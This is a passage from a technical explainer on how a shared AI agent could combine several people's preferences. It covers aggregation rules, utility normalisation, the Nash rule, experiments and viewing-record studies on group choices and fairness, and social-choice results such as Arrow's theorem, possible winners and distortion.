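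$$\text{profile merging: } f\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},\, a\right) \qquad \text{list merging: } \frac{\sum_i w_i f(p_i, a)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Predicting a rating from the average of John's and Mary's profiles gives the same result as averaging their predicted ratings if the prediction is linear in the profile. The rating model from the previous section is linear once the recommender has fixed the description of each film.

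The methods differ when the agent uses another aggregation rule. Suppose John likes thrillers as much as Mary dislikes them. The agent predicts that he would rate a thriller 9 and she would rate it 3, and that both would rate a documentary 6. Their average profile predicts 6 for both films. List merging with least misery would choose the documentary, but the merged profile no longer contains the separate preferences needed to make that choice.

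Profile merging and list merging also differ when predictions come from similar people, because the people most similar to a merged profile may not resemble any of the members. Merging profiles can still be useful when the agent knows little about each person. In Berkovsky and Freyne's data, users had rated about 14% of the recipes on average. With equal weights, profile merging scored 0.289 for accuracy and list merging scored 0.213. Recommending the most popular recipes to everyone scored 0.191, and separate recommendations for each individual scored 0.376. Only 38 families had more than one active user, and the test compared predictions with individuals' ratings, so it didn't show which method families would prefer for a shared meal.

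Felfernig and colleagues give other reasons to choose between merging profiles and merging lists. Members can inspect and negotiate a merged profile, which also means the system doesn't have to keep a record of each person's tastes. List merging can leave the final choice to the group by showing the top few items from each member's list. In their example with five travellers and ten destinations, taking everyone's top two produces a list of six places, including Vienna, which one traveller is predicted to rate only 1 out of 5.

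Short lists can also miss good compromises. If the television took one favourite from each viewer, it might pick A from John and Mary and B from Adam, leaving out E and F, the two items with the highest total.

### Does one person's 7 equal another's?

The additive rule requires people's ratings to share a common unit. If the agent doubles all of Adam's ratings, E and F no longer tie, and F wins by 35 to 33. Adding 3 to all of his ratings doesn't change the ranking, because every total rises by 3. Least misery requires the levels of people's ratings to be comparable as well. With 3 added to Adam's ratings, the lowest rating for E is 9 and the lowest for F is 8, so E wins instead of F.

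Rules that use only rankings avoid comparing well-being between people, but they discard the difference between mild and strong preferences. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue that making such comparisons is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of rules based on rankings alone.

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for adding utilities in 1955, in a theorem that Mongin (1994) states compactly. It concerns choices involving chance, such as a coin toss between two films, and makes three assumptions:

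- Each member's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions under which a person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility $u_i$.
- The preferences of whoever chooses for the group satisfy the same axioms, with a utility $U$.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the chooser. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

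Harsanyi proved that the chooser's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant:

$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i u_i(a) + b$$

An example shows why least misery fails these conditions. Suppose John's utility is 10 for a thriller, 2 for a romance and 6 for a comedy, while Mary's is 2, 10 and 6. A coin toss between the thriller and the romance gives each of them an expected utility of 6, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the comedy. By Pareto indifference, the agent must be indifferent too. But least misery scores the thriller and the romance at 2 each, so an agent that maximises expected value must score the coin toss at 2 and the comedy at 6. The Nash rule has the same problem, because it scores the coin toss at 20 and the comedy at 36. The additive rule scores both at 12.

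Someone who favours least misery can reject one of the assumptions, Pareto indifference for gambles. John and Mary might each be indifferent in advance between the coin toss and the comedy, but only the coin toss is certain to leave one of them with a bad evening. A chooser who cares about that could reasonably prefer the comedy. Others might think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving John his film, even though the additive rule scores these equally. That view conflicts with the assumption that the group's chooser should value a gamble only by its expected outcome.

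The three assumptions don't determine the weights. Adam's choices between gambles fit utilities of 2 and 6 just as well as 20 and 60, and switching from the first scale to the second leaves the agent's ranking unchanged if his weight is divided by ten. Under Pareto indifference alone, weights can also be zero or negative. Guaranteeing positive weights requires a stronger condition, under which the agent must prefer one option to another if some members prefer it and no member prefers the other.

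Harsanyi's earlier impartial-observer theorem, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* dates to 1953, gives a reason for equal weights. The theorem assumes an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group. But this observer has to judge whether it is better to be John watching a thriller or Adam watching a comedy, so the argument works only if people's utilities can be compared.

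People also disagree about what the utilities measure. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises an objection from the economist Amartya Sen that Harsanyi never connected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with well-being. If Mary would risk a dreadful film for the chance of a superb one and John wouldn't, they may differ only in how they feel about risk. Mongin argues that at least one of Sen's major objections has an answer, but the problem is worse for a shared agent because it usually has star ratings or viewing times, which nobody has tested against choices between gambles. The theorem therefore gives little direct support for adding up those ratings or times.

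Even if everyone uses the same scale, its steps may be unequal. Masthoff suggests that the difference between a 9 and a 10 is larger than between a 6 and a 7, and proposes converting ratings from 1 to 10 into −25, −16, −9, −4, −1, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. On that scale, E beats F by 45 to 41.

### Putting people on a common scale

One practical solution is to normalise, which means rescaling each person's utilities so that some measure of their spread is the same for everyone. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several ways to do this. Range normalisation sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Variance normalisation gives everyone the same variance, for example by subtracting a person's average $\bar u_i$ and dividing by their standard deviation $s_i$:

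$$\text{range: } \frac{u_i(a) - \min_b u_i(b)}{\max_b u_i(b) - \min_b u_i(b)} \qquad\qquad \text{variance: } \frac{u_i(a) - \bar u_i}{s_i}$$

Adam prefers F to E by 2 points, while John and Mary each prefer E by 1, so E and F tie when their ratings are added. Variance normalisation and range normalisation both turn this tie into a narrow win for E. Variance normalisation shrinks Adam's 2 points the most because his ratings have the largest standard deviation. Range normalisation gives John's 1 point more weight because his ratings cover the narrowest range.

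The two methods can also give different results. Suppose Adam and Mary have each rated ten films and must choose between a western and a musical.

- Adam gives the western 10, the musical 8, seven other films 9 and a horror film 1.
- Mary gives the western 7, the musical 10, four other films 10 and the last four 1.

| | Adam's preference for the western | Mary's preference for the musical | Winner |
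|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 2 | 3 | Musical |
| Range | 0.22 | 0.33 | Musical |
| Variance | 0.82 | 0.71 | Western |

Both people's ratings run from 1 to 10, so range normalisation gives a point the same weight for each of them. But Adam's range depends on a single horror film, and among the other nine films 2 points is a big difference for him. Variance normalisation therefore gives his 2 points more weight, and it gives Mary's 3 points less because her ratings vary so much. A single mistaken rating could distort Adam's range in the same way as the horror film.

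The result also depends on which options the agent uses to measure the spread. If it uses only the options available tonight and there are only two, both methods reduce to a majority vote. Suppose a thriller has utilities of 7, 2 and 7 and a comedy has 6 for everyone. The comedy wins on raw totals by 18 to 16. After range normalisation, each person gives 1 to their preferred film and 0 to the other, so the thriller wins by 2 to 1. Adam's strong dislike of the thriller then counts no more than each of the others' slight preference for it.

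*Statistical normalization methods* shows that normalising separately for each decision can lead to cycles, in which the agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It recommends measuring spread across all the choices a person might face. It tentatively argues that variance normalisation is the best way to give everyone an equal say.

The group may not want everyone to have an equal say, though. If Mary really cares less about films than Adam does, normalising removes a difference that ought to count. Normalising can also undo shrinkage. If Mary's estimates after shrinkage are 6.6 for thrillers and 6 for comedies, range normalisation across those two would turn them into 1 and 0, and the agent would treat a weak guess as a strong preference. An agent should correct for how a person uses the rating scale before it shrinks the estimates, and should not stretch them afterwards.

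Evidence that normalisation improves group recommendations is limited. Earlier work had found that normalisation improved predictions for individuals, but Najjar found that its effect on accuracy for groups depended on the conditions. Najjar followed previous research in taking the average of the members' preferences as the group's true preference. This kind of test measures how well a system predicts that average, so it can't show whether the average was the right target.

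### The Nash rule and the choice of zero

The Nash rule avoids the problem of units. If the agent doubles all of Adam's utilities, the product for every option doubles, so the ranking of the options stays the same. For the television, F would still win, with 1,296 to E's 1,260.

The rule in effect adjusts each person's weight automatically. Maximising the product of utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and a small gain to member $i$ raises that sum by about the gain divided by $u_i$. So when Adam's utilities double, each unit counts half as much. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes Nash's bargaining solution as a "collective" normalisation because it sets everyone's scales jointly.

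However, the rule depends on where each person's zero is. Suppose the agent sets each person's zero at their worst item, which John rates 3, Adam 1 and Mary 2. E then scores $7 \times 6 \times 7 = 294$ and F scores $6 \times 8 \times 6 = 288$, so the winner changes from F to E. Each viewer also gains a veto over their worst item, since a zero for anyone makes the product zero, whereas nobody has a veto on the original scale because it starts at 1.

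In Nash's bargaining theory, each person's zero is the utility they would get if the group failed to agree. For the film evening, that might be the utility of reading in another room. If Adam's utility is 5 for reading and 2 for the thriller, the thriller leaves him 3 points below his zero. The agent should consider only options that leave nobody below their zero. Otherwise it might multiply two people's losses together and get a positive score.

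This starting point is often easier to explain than a common unit of enjoyment, but the agent still has to estimate it. Someone with a good alternative gains less from any film, and the Nash rule gives extra weight to people who gain little. Adam would therefore have more influence the more he enjoys reading alone, even if his taste in films stayed the same. Whether that is fair depends on why a person's alternative is better. For example, if John owns the only other television in the house, the rule would give him more say over the shared one.

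## How real groups choose and what people judge fair

Some studies with people test which aggregation rule best predicts what a group will choose, others test which rule's choices look fair to outsiders, and others test which rule leaves the members satisfied. The answers can differ. For example, John, Adam and Mary might watch item A because John and Mary outvote Adam. A neighbour might call that unfair, but Adam might still enjoy the evening because he likes the company.

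If an agent learns to predict a family's choices and then recommends what it predicts, it will repeat any unfairness in those choices. Masthoff cites research showing that the person operating the remote control is most often the oldest male present. An agent trained on what such a household watches might learn his tastes and treat them as the family's.

### Choosing clips for John, Adam and Mary

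In Masthoff's first experiment, 39 computing students saw the ratings that John, Adam and Mary gave to the ten items. The students chose which clips the three should watch together if there was time for one, two, and so on up to seven, and they explained their choices.

Almost all the students started with F. Seven followed the additive rule exactly, five followed least misery and five followed average without misery. Another six followed least misery almost to the end. Nobody used plurality or Copeland.

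These counts depend on very few choices. The additive rule and least misery both allow the order F, E, H, D, J, so a student's first five clips can't show which of the two they were using. The rules first differ at the sixth clip, where the additive rule picks A, which Adam hates, and least misery picks G, which nobody much likes or dislikes.

Still, many students tried to spare Adam the two clips he rated lowest, A and I. Even several who followed no recognisable rule left out both. Others included A near the end, and one wrote that Adam "will just have to put up with it". Masthoff concluded that a television should use a rule that takes misery into account.

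Some students took equality too far. Eight chose G before D, although nobody rates G higher than D, and Adam and Mary both rate it lower. Two of the eight explained that they had looked at how much the ratings differed. A large penalty for disagreement produces the same mistake. An agent that copied people's choices would therefore sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

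Masthoff told about half the students that Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather, expecting them to give his preferences more weight. This information made no significant difference, and one student reported partly ignoring Adam's scores because of his age. Masthoff regarded this part of the experiment as unsuccessful, so it gives little guidance on when one member's preferences should get more weight.

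### Imagining how satisfied everyone would be

In the second experiment, 22 university staff were asked to imagine that they were John, watching with two friends. Each staff member looked at three sequences of clips and rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfied all three viewers would be. Seven or eight people judged each sequence.

Four of the sequences contained D, E, F, H and J and differed, apart from their order, only in the last clip:

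| Rule | Last clip | John | Adam | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Nash | I | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Average without misery | B | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Least misery | G | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The Nash sequence did best. It was the only one for which every participant gave every viewer at least a 4. Least misery did badly enough that Masthoff suggested dropping it from further tests, along with plurality and Copeland.

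The staff's comments help to explain this. Many staff marked a sequence down because it left out someone's favourite, especially clip A. They also thought Mary would be significantly less satisfied with the sequence ending in G than with the one ending in B, even though she rates both clips 5. Masthoff suggests this is because B at least pleases Adam, whereas G pleases nobody.

When people chose for others, many avoided both A and I for Adam's sake, but when people imagined how the evening would go, they accepted I and regretted missing A. Part of this difference may be chance, since there were so few participants. Nobody in either experiment watched any clips.

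A third experiment, with 34 students, tested whether ratings stay the same during an evening. The students rated seven news headlines, imagined watching an opening story, and then rated the headlines again. For some of them, the opening story was a fire in their own university building, with hundreds feared dead. Their average rating fell for all seven headlines, and even the rating for a win by their favourite sports team fell from 4.71 to 3.65. The example is extreme, but it means an agent can't assume that ratings from the start of the evening will still hold after the first programme.

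### What households watch together

Television records show what real groups chose, on a much larger scale. In *A Large-scale Exploration of Group Viewing Patterns*, Chaney, Gartrell and colleagues (2014) used June 2012 data from the audience research company Nielsen, which recorded what was on in a panel of American homes and who was watching. They kept only views of at least half a programme, which left 1,093,161 views by 50,200 people.

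Of these, 279,546 were group views, meaning that two or more members of a household each watched at least half of the same broadcast on the same day. This definition would also count two people who watched it in separate rooms. About 80% of group views involved pairs, most of them a man and a woman.

People watched different things with others than alone. Children spent about 30% of their viewing time on children's series when alone and about 50% with other children. Groups of men spent nearly twice as much of their time on sport as men watching alone. Adults watched more news by themselves.

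When adults and children watched together, they compromised on many kinds of programme. Adults watched fewer dramas and documentaries than usual, and children watched more. Sport was an exception. Adults watched as much of it with children as with other adults, and the children watched far more than they otherwise would. Viewing in mixed-age groups differed most from what the members watched alone.

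To test aggregation rules, the researchers first fitted a model to what each person watched alone. They measured its accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a programme someone watched above one they didn't. Guessing scores 50%, and the model scored 88.3% on individual views it hadn't seen before. The researchers then combined the members' predicted preferences to predict what groups watched:

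| Rule | AUC for group views |
|---|---|
| Most pleasure | 83.0% |
| Average | 82.6% |
| Least misery | 79.7% |

The order was the same in every type of group. The average scored within 0.4 points of most pleasure, and least misery scored 3.3 points below most pleasure. With so many views, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are too small to greatly change how often an agent would guess right.

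All three rules also make the same mistake. If both members of a couple are equally interested in a programme, their lowest, average and highest interest are the same number, so the rules all make the same prediction. In fact, when both had little interest, couples watched less often than this, and when both were keen they watched slightly more often. For couples made up of a man and a woman, the researchers therefore fitted a more flexible formula:

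$$\log\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_f p_f + \alpha_m p_m + \beta_f p_f^2 + \beta_m p_m^2 + \gamma_f p_f^3 + \gamma_m p_m^3 + \delta\, p_f p_m$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the woman and the man would each watch the programme alone, and $p_G$ is the probability that they watch it together. The squared and cubed terms allow the effect of one person's interest to grow or shrink as that interest rises, and the last term allows that effect to depend on the other person's interest.

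This formula scored 83.1% on new data, compared with 82.9% for most pleasure and 82.7% for the average. The overall gain is tiny, but Chaney and colleagues argue that it matters most for programmes that both people dislike, where a bad recommendation could make them lose trust in the system.

The fitted curves showed no obvious sign that men or women dominated these choices. In pairs of an adult and a child, a small rise in interest raised the chance of watching together more when it came from a reluctant child than when it came from an adult.

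It is unclear why the "most pleasure" rule predicted so well. Couples may take turns, as the researchers suggest, so that each evening they watch something one of them loves. Or one person may choose while the other reads in the same room. The records don't measure satisfaction, so they can't show whether the arrangement is fair or the same person always gets their choice. People may also tend to watch with those who share their tastes. If Adam leaves whenever a thriller comes on, the data will show only John and Mary watching thrillers.

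### Groups that talk before they choose

Viewing records leave out a group's discussion, which can change what people want. *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025) gives the example of a couple choosing furniture together, who may pick something quite different from what either would have bought alone.

Emamgholizadeh and colleagues analysed a study, run at several European universities, that recorded people's preferences before a discussion and the group's choice after it. Each of 282 people first ranked or rated ten travel destinations. They then formed 79 groups of up to five, talked face to face without seeing their earlier answers, and picked a place they would like to visit together.

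Averaging was the most accurate of the fixed rules. A model trained on other groups' choices did slightly better and was right almost half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the researchers reported that training significantly improved only the models based on least misery or on counts of first choices. The trained models also predicted popular destinations too often, so part of their advantage probably came from learning which places are popular rather than how groups settle disagreements.

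These tests used complete ratings, which a shared agent rarely has. When the researchers deleted some ratings at random, both the average and the trained model became less accurate, though the trained model's accuracy fell less.

The most pleasure rule predicted worse than every other rule in this study, although it had predicted best for television. This may be partly because of how people stated their preferences. In 55 of the 79 groups, people had ranked the destinations, and the researchers gave each person's first choice 10 points, the second 9, and so on. If four members had four different favourites, the rule gave all four destinations a score of 10, and the test picked one of them at random. Television preferences were predicted probabilities, which rarely tie. The decisions also differed, because a couple can take turns over many evenings of television, while each travel group chose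 once.

The researchers also asked ten people, all computer science students or colleagues, to guess each group's choice from its ratings. They were right 37% of the time on average, and the best of them reached 46%. The average, Nash and Copeland rules all did better than the typical person.

Evidence about satisfaction in these groups is mixed, and it comes from people judging a decision about a trip they had not taken. In early data from the study, conflict between the members' initial preferences made little difference to how satisfied they were with the final choice. *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023) cites later work by Delić and others on real tourism groups, which found that groups with more diverse preferences were generally less satisfied.

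A group's own choice isn't always best for it, either. *CAJO* notes that groups tend to decide better than individuals but can also agree without thinking critically, which psychologists call groupthink. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its prediction and look for similar but fairer options. In the film example, it might predict that the group will pick the thriller, then suggest a crime comedy that Adam would also enjoy.

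### What outsiders judge fair

Barile and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged recommendations for imaginary groups. In the first, 399 participants saw how four friends had rated three restaurants on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each participant saw one rule's recommendation and rated how much they agreed that it was fair to everyone, that the members would agree on it, and that the members would be satisfied. The "most pleasure" rule recommends C, which only Alex likes, and participants scored it much lower than the other rules on all three statements.

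The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Participants judged least misery, which recommends A, to be fairer than approval and majority (which picks the restaurant that most members like). Their judgments of least misery and the additive rule did not differ significantly, even though the additive, approval and majority rules all recommend B. Explaining the rule to some participants had no measurable effect. In an earlier experiment by Tran and others that used the same ratings, the majority and additive rules scored better than least misery. It is therefore unclear whether people think A or B is fairer.

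The second experiment tested whether the best rule depends on how alike the members' preferences are. Some earlier systems had instead chosen a rule by how close the members' relationships were. They used most pleasure for close friends, the average for weaker ties, and least misery for near-strangers. Barile and colleagues point out that this approach came from informal observation of a few groups.

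The experiment used groups of five people who had rated ten restaurants. In a uniform group, everyone had similar tastes, and in a divergent group, everyone's tastes differed. A coalitional group had two camps, and a minority group had one person whose tastes differed from everyone else's. Each of 288 participants judged one group of each type, which gave 1,152 assessments. The experiment added turn-taking, in which the members choose one after another.

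The most pleasure rule did worst for minority groups but was among the best for uniform groups, whose members have similar tastes, so one person's favourite is likely to suit the others. Turn-taking did well for uniform and coalitional groups, and the additive rule did best for divergent groups. Barile and colleagues recommend the additive rule when a group's configuration isn't clear.

But participants never judged a rule's first choice. In the scenario, the group had already visited the rule's top three restaurants, so the recommendation was its fourth. In the uniform group, whose members had similar tastes, the three highest totals were 23, 23 and 21, but the additive rule's fourth choice had a total of only 17. Members disagreed about that restaurant, rating it 2, 5, 5, 2 and 3. An agent choosing a single film for tonight faces a different problem, because its first choice may be one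 that everybody likes.

Another limitation is that the participants were outside the group. They could see everyone's ratings and weren't affected by the outcome, whereas a real member knows their own feelings, may not know the others', and has to eat the meal. Outsiders may also be poor judges of whether a group will agree, since the people who guessed the travel groups' choices were usually wrong. The participants' answers to the three statements were also strongly correlated (0.71 to 0.83), so they may have formed one general impression of each recommendation instead of judging its fairness and the members' satisfaction separately.

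### A model that picks the rule

If different groups need different rules, an agent could pick one for each group. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile built a system that does this with a language model trained to imitate human judgements. They found in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) that language models without such training often make the same recommendations as the additive rule.

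The system works in three steps:

1. It applies six rules to the members' ratings and gets a recommendation from each.
2. The language model scores each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and consensus, as if five survey participants had judged it.
3. The system averages all these scores and uses the rule with the highest average.

To train the model, the researchers used 890 of the 1,152 assessments from the earlier experiment. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote several possible justifications for the scores people had given, which expanded the data to 5,318 examples. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on these examples and chose the better one, which was based on OLMo-3-7B.

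Fine-tuning brought the distribution of the model's scores closer to that of people's scores. On fairness, for example, people's scores averaged 0.55 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.82 for a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned and 0.33 for the fine-tuned OLMo model. But the researchers compared overall distributions, using new groups that no person had judged, so a model could match people's distribution and still give high scores to the wrong groups.

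The researchers therefore tested the system's recommendations on 284 new participants, divided among seven conditions, one for each of the six rules and one for the rule the model picked. Each participant judged four groups, one of each configuration, in the same kind of restaurant scenario as before. The table shows the average scores on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Condition | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
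|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Approval | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Picked by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model's picks had the highest average scores for fairness and consensus, and turn-taking had the highest for satisfaction. The paper's abstract credits the model with the highest satisfaction, but the scores don't support this. On fairness, the model's picks averaged 0.21 points higher than turn-taking, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7.

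Across all groups, the condition had no significant effect on perceived fairness ($F = 1.98$, $p = 0.068$, with a significance threshold of 0.017), but it did have a significant effect on consensus. The group configuration had a much larger effect on fairness ($F = 49.69$, $p < 0.001$), so some kinds of group perceived less fairness whichever rule the system used. The differences between conditions also depended significantly on the configuration (interaction $F = 5.18$, $p < 0.001$).

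The model helped most in groups with clear divisions. In coalitional groups, participants judged its picks significantly fairer than those of the additive and approval rules. In minority groups, they expected members to be more satisfied with its picks than with those of the majority or most pleasure rules.

The test used only 16 groups, four of each configuration. The model picked the additive rule for six groups, turn-taking for four, least misery and most pleasure for two each, and approval and majority for one each. Where it picked the additive rule, participants in the model condition saw the same restaurant as those in the additive condition, so any difference in their scores was due to chance. The model's advantage over the additive rule must come from the other ten groups.

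A simpler system might do as well as Waterschoot and colleagues' model, which they compared with fixed rules but not with a short list of instructions such as "use turn-taking when there are two camps". For uniform groups, the model used only the most pleasure rule, both in the main test and in 40 further groups, as Barile and colleagues' findings would have suggested. For coalitional groups, it used all six rules at least once, so a short list might not reproduce those choices. The model also needs 30 separate assessments for each group, which can take several minutes on some hardware. That may be acceptable for planning a holiday, but it is too slow for choosing the next song.

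### Recognising the configuration from inferred preferences

In all these experiments, the ratings were complete and correct, so anyone could see which members agreed. A shared agent has to work this out from its own estimates, and shrinkage can hide a disagreement. Suppose the average rating for thrillers is 6 and $\lambda$ is 4, as in the earlier example. John and Mary have each rated 36 thrillers at an average of 9, and Adam has rated one thriller, at 2. The agent's estimates are 8.7 for John, 8.7 for Mary and 5.2 for Adam. If Adam has rated no thrillers, his estimate is 6.

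The agent may then see three people who don't mind thrillers, when two love them and one can't stand them. If it picks a rule based on how the group's preferences are split, it might treat the group as uniform and use the most pleasure rule, which suits uniform groups but did worst for groups with a minority. Choosing a rule for each group therefore works only if the agent knows enough about the group's quietest member.

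## What social choice theory guarantees when votes are predicted

If a shared agent underestimates how much Adam dislikes thrillers, it can choose one even if its aggregation rule is fair. Social choice theorists have studied how far a group's choice can go wrong when some preferences are missing and, more recently, when a model has predicted all of them. They have proved useful guarantees, but some hold only when there are many voters or when prediction errors cancel out.

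### Arrow's theorem

The field's best-known result concerns votes that are complete and accurate. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule must produce a consistent group ranking whatever the members' rankings are. If it puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, it must put $x$ above $z$.
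- If every member prefers $x$ to $y$, the group ranking must put $x$ above $y$.
- The group's order for $x$ and $y$ must depend only on how each member orders those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No member may be a dictator, whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

Majority voting fails the first. Suppose John ranks the films thriller, comedy, documentary; Adam ranks them comedy, documentary, thriller; and Mary ranks them documentary, thriller, comedy. Two of the three prefer the thriller to the comedy, two prefer the comedy to the documentary, and two prefer the documentary to the thriller. Whichever film the agent picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

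The Borda count fails the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the options are a thriller, a comedy and the comedy's two sequels, and each person's ranking gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. John and Mary rank the thriller first, then the comedy, then the sequels. Adam ranks the comedy first, then the sequels, then the thriller. The comedy wins by 7 points to 6. If Adam moves the thriller up to second place, the thriller wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

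Arrow's theorem allows a voting rule to work for some sets of preferences. For example, majority voting doesn't produce cycles when the options lie along a line, such as room temperatures, and each person prefers settings closer to their own ideal. Three people sharing a thermostat can therefore avoid cycles by using majority voting.

An agent that holds utilities has more information than the rankings Arrow's rules use. The additive rule and least misery both meet all four conditions if the third is restated to let the group's order for $x$ and $y$ depend on members' utilities for those two options. But both rules depend on comparing utilities between people, and Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each person's utilities have their own arbitrary unit and zero. An agent that predicts John's ratings on John's scale and Adam's on Adam's therefore still faces Arrow's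 impossibility until it puts them on a common scale.

Rescaling each person's utilities across tonight's options doesn't solve this, because adding a film can then change how the group ranks the others, which violates the third condition. The Nash rule needs a meaningful zero on each person's utility scale, but it doesn't need a unit shared between people.

### When some preferences are missing

Suppose the choice is between a thriller, a comedy and a documentary, and the agent uses the Borda count. John ranks them thriller, comedy, documentary, and Adam ranks them comedy, documentary, thriller. Mary hasn't said anything, but the agent can work out the totals for each of the six rankings she might have.

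| Mary's ranking | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller, comedy, documentary | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Thriller, documentary, comedy | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comedy, thriller, documentary | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Comedy, documentary, thriller | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Documentary, thriller, comedy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Documentary, comedy, thriller | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Konczak and Lang (2005) introduced the terms "possible winner" and "necessary winner" for votes in which some preferences are missing. A possible winner is an option that wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a necessary winner is one that wins under all of them. The voting rule and the parts of the rankings that the agent knows determine which options are possible or necessary winners. Once there is a necessary winner, nothing the agent could still learn about the members' rankings would change the result.

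If ties count as wins, all three films are possible winners here and none is a necessary winner. The agent could ask Mary whether she prefers the comedy or the documentary. If she picks the comedy, only the first, third and fourth rows remain. The comedy wins or ties in each, so it is now a necessary winner and the agent can stop asking.

When there are only a few films, an ordinary program can check every case, which is safer than asking a language model to reason through them. In tests on allocation and matching problems, Hosseini and colleagues found that models often seemed to aim for a particular solution concept but then chose an outcome that didn't satisfy it.

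Often there is no necessary winner, but the agent still has to choose. Lu and Boutilier (2011) proposed choosing by minimax regret. For each option, the agent finds the most points by which that option could trail the winner, then picks the option with the smallest such number. In the table, the comedy could trail by at most 1 point, the thriller by 3 and the documentary by 4, so the agent picks the comedy. This method uses the same input as before, but it gives a single choice and a limit on how many points that choice can fall short. The agent can keep asking questions until that limit is too small to matter.

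Neither method uses probabilities. If the agent is 95% sure that Mary likes comedies, both still give full weight to the rankings in which she puts the comedy last. This caution makes sense when the agent knows almost nothing about her, but it ignores good evidence when the agent has watched films with her for years.

### The cost of using only rankings

A complete ranking still doesn't show how much Adam prefers the comedy. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced distortion to measure how much total utility a voting rule can lose because this information is missing. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the largest total utility available to the total utility the rule obtains.

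Suppose there are two films and each person's utilities for them add up to 1. John and Mary prefer the thriller and Adam prefers the comedy, so the majority picks the thriller. In the worst case for that choice, John and Mary have utilities of about 0.5 for each film, while Adam's are 0 for the thriller and 1 for the comedy. The comedy's total utility is then about 2, twice the thriller's. Picking the comedy could lose more utility. If John and Mary care only about the thriller and Adam is almost indifferent, the thriller's total is about 2.5, five times the comedy's.

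A voting rule takes people's rankings and chooses an option. Its guarantee is a limit on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility any option could provide to the total utility of the option chosen. This guarantee gets much weaker as options are added. When each person's utilities sum to 1, the distortion of any rule that picks a winner without using chance grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Boutilier and colleagues (2015) showed that choosing by a carefully designed lottery reduces this to little more than the square root. If people's utilities are unrestricted, distortion has no limit.

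People's inconsistency can help. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) analyses voters whose choices are partly random, so that they pick their preferred option more reliably the more they prefer it. A parameter $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow utilities. In a very large electorate, the distortion of Borda is at most

$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many options there are. At $\beta = 5$, this is about 5.07, and the limit falls as choices become more random. That sounds odd, but someone who only slightly prefers thrillers will sometimes choose a comedy, whereas someone who can't stand comedies won't. A shared agent has few members, but it may see each of them choose many times, and their inconsistencies could reveal strength of preference in the same way.

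### Why average estimates are not always enough

An agent that predicts utilities usually has a range of plausible values for each person. Replacing each range with its average before applying the aggregation rule works for the additive rule but not for least misery.

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between two restaurants, X and Y. X gives Ana a utility of 5 for certain. It gives Ben either 9 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 5, because the agent doesn't know whether he likes spicy food. Y gives both of them 4.

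| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 10 | 8 |
| Lowest average | 5 | 4 |
| Expected minimum | 3 | 4 |

For the additive rule, the agent needs only the averages, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. This holds even if the agent's errors about Ana and Ben are related.

Least misery applied to the averages picks X by 5 to 4. But nobody will ever experience Ben's average. If he likes spicy food, the lower of the two utilities is Ana's 5, and if he doesn't, it is his own 1. The expected minimum for X is therefore 3, and Y wins by 4 to 3. In general,

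$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i u_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i]$$

so an agent that puts averages into least misery will tend to overrate options it knows little about. Shrinkage doesn't help, because it improves the estimate of the average without showing how far Ben's true utility might be from it.

The Nash rule is ambiguous here. X has the larger expected product, 25 against 16. But if the agent instead maximises the expected sum of logarithms, Y narrowly wins, with $\ln 16$ against $\ln 15$. The product and the sum of logarithms give the same ranking when utilities are certain, but when they are uncertain, a developer who chooses the Nash rule also has to choose which of the two to average.

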